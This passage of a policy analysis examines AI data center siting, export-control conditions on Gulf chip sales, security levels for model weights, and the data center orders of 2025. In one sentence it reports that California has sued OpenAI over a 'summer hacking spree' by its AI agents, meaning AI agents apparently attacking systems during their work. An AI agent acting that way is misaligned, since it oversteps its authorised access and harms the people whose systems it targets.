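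The first approvals were small. Even at the 3.9 kilowatts that a newer Rubin chip needs, 35,000 chips would use less than 140 megawatts. That number of chips is about 6 percent of the 600,000 that Humain said it wanted. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, a think tank, still saw the approvals as a regulatory precedent. A year later, the Qatari deal allowed more than four times as many chips as the two approvals together.

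The published terms are brief and mostly meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. None of them mentions which models a customer may train or whether anyone must test those models. When the department announced the 2025 approvals, BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". It promised to monitor compliance, and the July rule says that BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but neither the announcement nor the rule describes an inspection or a penalty at a Gulf site.

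These terms are brief, but on paper they impose more obligations on Qatar's state AI company than a developer has at an ordinary American site. A developer that buys chips for a data center on private land in Texas needs no export license, so it accepts no conditions on physical access, remote access or customers in return for the chips.

The July rule weakened this leverage in the UAE. It sets no limit on how many chips G42, the Emirati government or the eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) may receive. When a shipment needs no license, BIS has nothing to attach conditions to, so any security terms must come from elsewhere, such as the U.S.-UAE technology agreement of May 2025.

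Some limits still apply. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, stress that every end user must be on the approved list, so G42 cannot buy chips license-free on behalf of an unlisted firm. An exporter still needs a license if the chips are for a company headquartered in China, or if the exporter knows they will be used to train a model for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence.

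Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on April 6, 2027 and have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then. BIS is in effect seeking authority over the owner because the site is outside its jurisdiction. If G42 did become American, the US government could subpoena its records and fine it, but agents would still need Emirati permission to enter the building.

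BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family. The investment gives outsiders a reason to wonder whether officials would refuse MGX a license if they should, though it does not prove that the family's business influenced the rule.

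### The worldwide rule that never took effect

The Biden administration had designed a more systematic way to keep leverage over chips abroad. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, but companies could avoid applying for each shipment by getting their data centers validated. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could get one authorization to build almost anywhere, while others could get one for specified locations. American companies with the broader status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also controlled exports of model weights.

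Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Trump was in Abu Dhabi on May 15 to unveil the 5-gigawatt campus.

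BIS left the text in its regulations for another 18 months and used it. The July 2026 rule that took the UAE off a list of countries of concern would otherwise have ended most of the chip controls on the UAE. To keep the controls on unapproved buyers there, BIS relied on the worldwide license requirement, which it was declining to enforce nearly everywhere else.

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule may have opened a gap in Southeast Asia. With the worldwide requirement suspended, it became unclear whether Chinese companies could buy restricted chips without a license through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether some had done so. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that a company headquartered in China still needed a license wherever it operated, under a requirement that predated the rule.

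Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad, for example by logging in to a data center in Malaysia. In November BIS issued a rule to restrict this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

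*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licenses, and that lawmakers were already looking into Megaspeed, a Chinese company involved in $12 billion of Nvidia chip deals. Some of those chips may have ended up in China.

### Whether chip controls make location unimportant

If American officials can attach conditions to chips anywhere in the world, it is fair to ask why the chips need to be in the United States. The November rule supports this objection because it applies to a data center in Malaysia that may have no American owner, and it affects which customers that data center can serve. No comparable federal license governs how a developer uses its chips domestically.

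Export leverage works slowly. Suppose a foreign campus has 100,000 chips and expects another 100,000 next year. Washington can threaten to withhold half of the planned fleet, a serious threat to a host that wants to stay near the frontier. But withholding those chips wouldn't affect the ones already there or stop a training run that ends this month. The leverage shrinks as the campus fills up, and grows again when the chips age and the host needs new ones. The leverage would also weaken if Chinese manufacturers began to sell chips good enough to replace American ones.

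Export leverage also depends on current policy, which has shifted considerably. The government wrote a worldwide rule and then declined to enforce it, and it loosened controls on the UAE and then tightened them on Southeast Asia. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia H200-class chips to China. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome condition might disappear if the buyer waited.

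Export controls are a decent substitute for having data centers on US soil when the danger builds up over years, such as a rival slowly gathering compute, but a poor one when officials have to find out what is happening inside a building or stop it quickly. Texas is also preferable because it is less exposed to missile attack, a risk that license conditions can't reduce.

### Powers that nobody uses

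Critics of the jurisdiction argument can also point out that a power protects no one if the government never uses it, and the United States has seldom used its own. Companies no longer have to report large training runs. The July 2025 order ended Biden's offer of federal land, the one program that would have tied model testing to the site. CAISI's agreements and the June 2026 framework are both voluntary for companies. The government did stop a frontier model with its letter to Anthropic, but it acted under export law, out of concern about foreign access.

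States have been more willing to act. California has sued OpenAI over what the headline of another Johnson report calls the "summer hacking spree" of its AI agents. The suit shows that American law can be used against a developer after something goes wrong, but that is far from having an inspector stop a dangerous training run beforehand.

Moving a gigawatt of AI compute from Abu Dhabi to Texas today protects it from Iranian missiles and an intrusive host government, but it also removes whatever security terms came with the export approval. The compute becomes subject to strong federal powers, though officials have not yet used them to check what a frontier data center is doing.

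Defenders of domestic siting reply that it lets Congress regulate the compute later if opinion shifts. A data center lasts for decades, and policy can change faster than one can be built. The Trump administration abolished the reporting duty in January 2025 and was asking for early access to frontier models 17 months later, while the Abilene site took about two years to build.

The oversight benefit of building at home depends on how likely a law is and how much a domestic location would help it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40 percent chance of a strong testing law during a site's life, and that the law would be 80 percent effective at a site in the United States, 50 percent at a foreign site run by an American company and 20 percent at a foreign site run by a foreign company. Building at home then adds 12 percentage points of expected effectiveness if the alternative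 is a foreign site run by an American company (0.4 × 30) and 24 points if it is one run by a foreign company (0.4 × 60). In this example, the benefit is half as large for American companies, which now lead the frontier.

Two things further reduce the safety benefit of building compute where Congress can regulate it. The United States already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters before the federal program began, so Congress could already regulate most of the world's AI compute. A law might also come too late. If AI starts to automate AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the models that matter most could be finished before Congress acts.

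A government can also use its power over domestic developers to reduce caution. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A federal court blocked the designation, according to Fudan University, so American law both empowered and limited the government in this case. Still, officials used their power to try to remove a restriction that a developer had placed on its own models. Concentrating frontier compute in one country makes that country's choices matter more, whether they favor caution or not.

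### The bills in Congress

The reply about keeping options open depends mainly on Congress, which has not yet passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for federal testing. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would leave testing to later laws.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is more direct. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most compute-intensive models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. Its bipartisan sponsorship makes it a more plausible starting point than the moratorium. Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

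A testing law of this kind would depend only modestly on where the chips are, because it would bind the developer. A company that trained its model in Abu Dhabi would still need American permission to sell it to Americans. Location would matter more for models that a developer never releases, since a rule triggered by a product launch would miss a dangerous system kept in-house. To find one, officials would need reports on training runs and the right to check them on site. Having the chips on American territory helps most with this kind of oversight, which is also the kind that federal law now requires least.

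## What security assessments say about frontier data centers

Theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service undoes both of the main benefits that supporters expect from building at home, a lead over rivals and American legal control. The thief closes much of the gap without paying for the training, and then runs the model on chips that American officials can't inspect. A judge who could stop a training run in Texas can't recall the stolen copy. Fist strongly favors fast construction, but in his proposal for rebuilding.tech he warns that a massive buildout "will count for little" if developers cannot secure the resulting systems.

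Security and the buildout both affect the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. If, to use invented numbers, the American lead is 0.2 and there is an even chance that a theft erases it, the expected lead is 0.1. Halving the chance of theft raises the expected lead to 0.15. This is the same 50 percent gain as in the earlier table, where a faster buildout raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. A real theft would probably erase only part of the lead, because the thief would still need chips to run the model and would have to steal its successor too.

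### Five levels of protection

Most discussions of this problem use a scale from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it.

| Level | Strongest attacker the system should probably stop | What that attacker can bring |
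|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by such a state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

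The security levels are unevenly spaced. An attacker at the top level has a hundred times the budget of one at the level below, so a site that reaches SL4 is still far from SL5.

The top level is also hard to verify. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious state operations. An inspector can check whether a site has particular doors, chips and staff rules, but must use judgment to decide whether those would stop an attack by a thousand experts.

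### Where companies stand now

Developers do not publish the security level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force could offer only a personal estimate, and said that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops. The task force is a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that its members don't think any developer has reached it yet. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security both contributed to its draft standard, though they don't necessarily endorse it.

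*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly warns that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against the most capable states. These assessments are opinions from people who know the field and want better security, not results of inspections, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. It is fairly safe to conclude that a gap exists, because companies have strong reasons to advertise good security and none claims SL5.

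Developers have to protect the methods and know-how that make models better, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the 2024 framework to these and proposes five security levels for them too. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods, as RAND points out, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a good one may take only a short conversation to pass on.

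A well-guarded data center does little to keep algorithmic advances from rivals. In the earlier illustrative case, where hardware grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, a rival that learned a full year of algorithmic advances would immediately triple its effective compute. That is worth about five months of progress at the frontier's pace, a large part of an American lead recently measured at three to ten months.

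VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results and use them. It is unclear whether all of the companies did. Poor security can therefore force a slowdown, because if officials can't rely on a company to keep a discovery secret, about all they can do is ask it not to make the discovery.

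VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. American oversight is therefore probably stronger than the published rules suggest. That oversight covers the models, while the companies remain responsible for their own security.

### Standards that don't exist yet

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that commonly used data center security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new standards in July 2025. A year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that there are still no established standards, guidelines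 or best practices specifically for AI data centers.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the servers, storage and networks and who can use them. It leaves the building, perimeter, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. The draft lays the groundwork for guidelines but does not yet contain a full set, and private companies will be free to ignore it.

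Outside groups have gone further. At a NIST (2026) workshop in July, the SL5 Task Force presented its draft and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3. This work begins to provide the material for a federal requirement, but developers are already designing the sites that will open in 2028.

### What protection costs in time

Thiergart and colleagues limited their draft to protections that companies have to plan years ahead, because these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They start from the federal rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The protected zone needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding that keeps radio signals in. Its entrances need two interlocking doors. At least two authorized people have to be present whenever anyone is inside. The network has no outside connection.

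These rules are hard to apply in a data center, where many pipes and cables run through the walls and every opening has to keep the barrier intact. Architects can plan for this in a new building, but adding the protection later means working around running machines or switching them off. Some of the protection also has to be built into the chips, so that they can guard the weights even if someone has tampered with the server around them. Current commercial chips only partly do this, and designers need years to add such features.

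Guo and Tomlinson agree that including security from the start lowers the cost of fixing problems later, and IAPS thinks it is both simpler and cheaper. The size of the savings is much less clear. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to test whether advanced protections are feasible and what they cost, which suggests that reliable figures do not exist.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that opening a year late would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss scales with size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, a little over a tenth of the $47 billion that Foxconn estimates it costs to build one. At the same rate, a three-month delay would cost that site about $1.3 billion.

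By this arithmetic, a developer would do better to spend $1 billion on shielding and guards that add no time than to undergo a free security review that delays the opening by three months. Protections that can proceed alongside construction, such as vetting staff early or ordering better chips in advance, are therefore much easier for developers to accept than an inspection at the end. By the same figures, a federal permit that saved a year would be worth several billion dollars per gigawatt to a developer, which would pay for a lot of security.

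The SL5 draft would also slow some research. It puts the systems that can read the weights in an enclave inside a single building and physically limits how quickly data can leave the enclave. Only tested and signed code may run there, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. They could still experiment on the wider protected network, but trying an idea directly on the newest model would take longer. Fist wants federal help to offset competitive penalties like this one.

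The single-building rule is also hard to follow when power is scarce, because developers that can't get enough electricity in one place have a reason to split a training run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits may make multi-site training infeasible, or force developers to do it very differently, and they list the problem among their open questions. Federal acceleration could help security here by providing sites with enough land and power for a whole training run, which would remove the reason to split it.

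### Whether new sites are safer

Supporters of the buildout can argue that because old data centers are hard to retrofit, the country should want new ones to replace them soon. The stock of chips is also growing 4-fold a year, so three quarters of the chips running a year from now are not installed yet. Security requirements for new sites would therefore cover most compute soon after the first of those sites opened.

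RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the best evidence that SL5 data centers are technically possible. It sets out a design for purpose-built facilities that run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. Because users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They would not protect a model during training, and RAND's advice to begin detailed design and prototyping implies that none has been built yet.

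New sites lower the risk of theft only if the most valuable weights are moved out of older sites and into them. Every data center that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. Suppose that ten older sites each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If the developer adds ten new sites with a 1 percent chance each and keeps using the old ones, the total rises to about 26 percent, because there are more copies to steal. If it removes the weights from the old sites, the total falls to about 10 percent. A faster buildout can therefore raise the risk of theft even when the new sites are more secure.

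The argument also holds only if someone builds the protections in. A developer in a hurry, with no standard to meet, may well put up an ordinary building that will be hard to secure in the 2030s. President Biden's January 2025 order tied federal sites to tighter security, but Trump revoked it before any such site existed. A military base's guarded perimeter helps, but keeping intruders out is only one of the protections Thiergart and colleagues describe.

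### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It also addresses data center security, with two provisions that directly concern where models run and how well companies protect them.

Under one of them, officials had 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. Trump said the roadmap should include new AI facilities for the government's own use, with high security requirements, if money is available. A secure government facility would protect the copy of a model that the military uses, but not the copies the developer keeps elsewhere.

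The other provision, which is more relevant to theft, gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Officials may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises, help vet employees and improve the physical and digital security of data centers. Help with vetting may be the most useful, because Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be good enough for SL5.

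The partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum sets no security level for companies that accept. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also describes them as an offer. Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, had proposed a much larger, national effort covering hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations together.

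Trump was stricter about the government's own access to AI. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen explains that the agencies rely on infrastructure they do not own, so they use contracts and partnerships to influence the companies that do. Officials could use the same contracts to require companies to protect model weights, but Trump did not direct them to.

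Another memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-12, sets firmer requirements for the government's own systems. According to the National Law Review (2026), cloud companies accredited to host national security systems must prepare to submit their security settings to a federal committee within 120 days. A developer that trains a frontier model for its own use has no equivalent duty, even if a foreign government would value the model more than most of the data in national security systems.

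Better buildings also would not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the White House accused China in April of "industrial-scale" distillation. Trump's partnerships are supposed to address this too. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log questions and answers to spot suspicious patterns, and a company can add this protection to an existing site without rebuilding it.

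Both deadlines have passed, and as of early December the administration does not appear to have published the roadmap or named a partner company, though some of the work may be classified. Officials and developers are certainly in contact, mostly about testing under the voluntary framework of June 2, in which the NSA has a central role, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Officials can learn from this kind of testing which models would be most dangerous in the wrong hands, but protecting the data centers that hold those models is separate work, and the public record does not show whether it has begun.

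## What the 2025 executive orders required and removed

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It would have required a company that wanted federal land for a frontier data center to protect its model weights, open its models to government evaluators and tell officials who its investors were. President Trump revoked the order on July 23 through Executive Order 14318, which contains none of these requirements.

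An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not bind companies directly, so Biden's terms would have applied to a developer only through the lease it signed.

### What a lease would have required

In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Biden directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites where a company could build a frontier AI data center, defined as one able to produce a frontier model. Companies would bid for the sites, and the winners could apply for a lease and fast permits.

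Each bidder had to describe the training it planned to do at the site and submit a lab security plan, including rules on which people and materials could enter. Officials had to weigh the bidder's safety and security measures as one of 16 selection criteria, which also included financing, water use and experience with similar construction.

Section 4(h) set out ten terms for the leases. Term (iv) required developers to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security to protect assets including model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, would choose from existing standards and then write guidelines for frontier training. A developer signing in 2025 would probably have followed general-purpose standards, since there were none yet for AI data centers specifically.

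A separate clause, 4(i), gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at its sites. The regulations had to include penalties and meet the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own land. No other security or testing provision in the order carried a penalty, and Trump revoked the order about six months before the regulations were due.

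Term (v) required developers to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute for joint research and for evaluations of "national-security or other significant risks". That wording is broad enough to include loss of control, whereas the voluntary framework of June 2026 covers only hacking. The term applied to any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the federal site, so a developer that trained a model on private land in Texas and ran a copy on an Air Force base would have opened that model to evaluation.

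Term (vii) required recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security, without setting an interval. It also required developers to give the government access to their models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates. The Biden White House, in a summary published by the American Public Power Association, described evaluations of both the models' risks and their potential uses for national security. The government would have been a customer as well as a tester, which would have given it a reason to want powerful models.

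Term (vi) required developers to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there. It also let officials require developers to limit the involvement of anyone the officials considered a national security risk. Guards and encryption do little against an owner who can ask for information, so this term addressed a path to theft that the security standards might have missed.

Term (x) required developers to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced processors made in the United States, or submit a plan for adopting them. This was mainly industrial policy. A foreign government might find American-made chips a little harder to tamper with or cut off, but making chips in Arizona instead of Taiwan does not make the models that use them safer.

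The remaining five terms dealt with the construction schedule, costs, computing time for small companies and, in two cases, clean energy. Developers had to pay for everything, including environmental reviews and the market value of the land. They also had to secure enough new clean electricity to match the site's consumption hour by hour. Solar panels without storage would not have been enough, because the site would also have needed clean power at night.

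### How much the terms would have bound developers

The lease terms covered only federal land. If the two departments had leased six one-gigawatt sites, those would have made up about 2 percent of the roughly 260 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply for 2026 to 2030. The terms could have covered a much larger share of frontier models, because Biden intended the sites for frontier developers and the testing term applied to any model that ran there.

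The order also gave officials discretion. The secretaries of defense and energy had to require the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national security or the public interest. A secretary who doubted that the law allowed a testing clause in a lease, or who thought the clause would delay an urgent project, could have left it out. Bidders had to submit security plans only if both secretaries agreed that this served national defense, national security or the public interest. Like most executive orders, this one gave outsiders no right to sue if officials ignored it.

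Under Biden's lease terms, no test result required a developer to fix a model, delay its release or switch it off, not even a finding that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent rather than an enforceable contract, so a reluctant company could probably have signed one and then cooperated as little as possible.

Even so, the testing term would have required developers without a voluntary agreement with the institute to accept evaluation as a condition of getting a federal site. It would have added little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had such agreements.

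Biden's terms were demanding for what he offered. A developer would have paid market value for the land, bought clean power and accepted tests in return for a site and faster permits. Biden offered no new money and only asked agencies to check whether their existing loan programs could help. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land. Trump revoked the order before any company had to choose.

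### The Energy Department's land request

The conditions in Executive Order 14141 began to disappear before the order was revoked. In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), released on April 7, the Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and asked companies which ones they wanted and on what terms. The department cited Trump's January 23 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, but not Executive Order 14141, which remained in force for another three and a half months.

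Even so, they kept much of Biden's program. They used his target dates, with construction to start by the end of 2025 and the sites to open by the end of 2027. They also suggested, in wording close to Biden's, that developers should bear all costs, including those of transmission companies, and that payments in kind might count toward the total.

The section on possible lease terms does not include security standards, an evaluation agreement or investor checks. The questions for companies mention physical security and cybersecurity only as "potential challenges" of building on the department's land. Officials also asked whether companies would share computing time with researchers and which government data they want for training models, but not how anyone would test those models.

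The omission broke no rule, because Biden's terms applied to leases and this was only a call for comments. Officials could have added the terms later. But it looks as though someone went through the order's conditions and kept the financial ones without the safety ones.

Mondaq's legal analysis *Trump Administration Makes Move to Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025) called the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order and noted that it no longer required clean energy, but did not mention model testing. In January, Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) had suggested that AI infrastructure might be common ground between the two administrations. They did agree on using federal land and building quickly, but not on the conditions.

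### What Trump's order offers

Executive Order 14318 takes up four pages of the Federal Register, compared with 21 for Biden's order. The table compares what each president offered and asked for.

| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Frontier AI data centers on Defense and Energy land | AI data centers above 100 megawatts on any land, and the equipment they depend on |
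| Federal help | Land at market value, faster permits | Land, faster permits, lighter environmental review, possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Security of model weights | Adherence to federal standards | No requirement |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute, recurring assessments | No requirement |
| Investors | Disclosure, and limits on anyone officials consider a risk | No requirement |
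| Chips | A share of US-made processors, or a plan to adopt them | No requirement, but chip factories can receive support |
| Electricity | New clean supply, matched hour by hour | No requirement, but gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can receive support |
| Target dates | Construction by January 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 | None for leases or construction |

A project qualifies for Trump's program if it meets the $500 million or 100-megawatt threshold, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A data center must exceed 100 megawatts in every case, because the order defines data center projects as AI facilities above that size. The $500 million test therefore matters mostly for supporting projects such as pipelines or transformer factories.

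A threshold of 100 megawatts excludes small AI sites. That is enough power for about 25,600 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and such a site would cost about $4.7 billion at Foxconn's prices. But the threshold doesn't distinguish sites used to train frontier models from sites used only to answer customers' questions. Biden's definition depended on which models a site could produce, which also determines whether those models are worth testing.

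Trump also made it easier for agencies to fund projects. Under section 5(c), agencies must presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control over it, so the aid by itself does not trigger an environmental review. For a $47 billion site, agencies could provide up to about $23.5 billion under this presumption. The presumption concerns environmental law and does not stop an agency from attaching a safety condition to a loan.

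Trump's order made military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which concerns protecting the base and the people on it. A commander could use this wording to demand fences or background checks. The order does not forbid conditions on model weights or testing, so officials could still ask for them in individual leases.

On paper, the federal government offered developers the most help just as it dropped its safety conditions. A developer might have rejected Biden's terms in exchange for land at market value. It would have had more reason to accept them for a loan guarantee worth billions, although Congress would first have to provide the funds.

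### The official explanation

Trump's order revokes Biden's in a single sentence and gives no reason. In a fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House wrote that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The fact sheet does not mention the security standards, model evaluations or investor checks.

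The complaint about climate is fair. Besides the two lease terms on clean energy, Biden's order had long passages on geothermal zones, clean power and connecting it to the grid, and the hour-by-hour matching rule would have been expensive.

The complaint about DEI has little support in the text of Biden's order. The word "diversity" appears only in a passage on geology, "inclusion" only in one on suitable terrain, and "equity" only in a standard legal disclaimer. The order did include terms on union-friendly labor practices, tribal consultation, small businesses, and air pollution near the sites, and officials may have had those in mind.

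Neither complaint applies to the security and testing terms, and Trump could have deleted the climate terms and kept the rest. He had done something similar in June 2025, when his order *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed two days after the data center order. This suggests that nobody with enough influence wanted to save the lease terms, though it doesn't show that anyone specifically opposed them.

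### Whether speed explains it

Trump's stated aim of building quickly is a good explanation for why he dropped the clean power requirement. A developer that had to wait for new nuclear or geothermal plants would have opened its data center much later than one that could burn gas.

Speeding up construction is a poor explanation for dropping the testing term. Officials and a developer could sign an evaluation agreement during construction, since the site would have no models to test until its chips were running. Evaluations might later delay a model's release, but not construction.

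The security terms are a closer case. OpenAI (2025) complained to the White House that FedRAMP approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents, with no clear evidence of better protection. Biden asked for hardware rules that conformed to FedRAMP standards, which is different from requiring FedRAMP approval, and a developer could have done much of the work during the roughly two years it takes to build a large site. But a developer could reasonably have worried about a year-long security approval after construction, which could have cost a large site billions of dollars.

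Biden wanted speed too, but with conditions. He described competitors as already "racing to take the lead", and wanted winning bidders chosen by June 30, 2025, and construction under way by January 1, 2026. Those dates would probably have slipped, since, as Gibson Dunn noted, projects this large often take years to permit and start. Trump set no date for leasing land, and the Army's deadline for proposals on its nine bases is January 18, 2027, more than a year after Biden's target for breaking ground.

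### Whether officials distrusted the AI Safety Institute

Two of the lease terms depended directly on the AI Safety Institute, and the new administration distrusted Biden's work on AI from the start. On January 20, Trump revoked the 2023 order under which NIST had developed some of the guidelines that term (iv) was supposed to use. Three days later, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, he told David Sacks and other advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

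The institute's future was still uncertain in March. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, while Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve it. An Energy Department official considering lease terms that month would have had to name a partner that might not exist when the leases were signed. This could help explain why the April request did not mention evaluations, though that is an inference from the timing.

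The explanation is weaker by July. The Commerce Department had renamed the institute CAISI in June, and the AI Action Plan, which Trump released on the same day as the data center order, assigned CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists that section among the plan's most promising parts. Officials who trusted CAISI with this work could have kept the testing term and changed the name in it.

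The administration seems to have objected more to the institute's earlier agenda than to testing. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, but kept the framework itself.

### A preference for voluntary deals

The Action Plan points more clearly to another reason, which is that commercial developers could choose whether to take part. CAISI would evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and federal agencies would work with companies to help them protect their technology. The plan called for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but only for military and intelligence use.

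The plan also calls for "removing all extraneous policy requirements" from factory projects funded under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. This is the closest the plan comes to a general rule against using federal support to pursue other policy goals. Officials did not apply it to data center land in writing, so extending it there is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

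The administration was willing to put conditions on federal support. In the same plan it proposed a binding safety requirement that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers for signs of biological weapons work, and it wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan would also limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias" and steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws.

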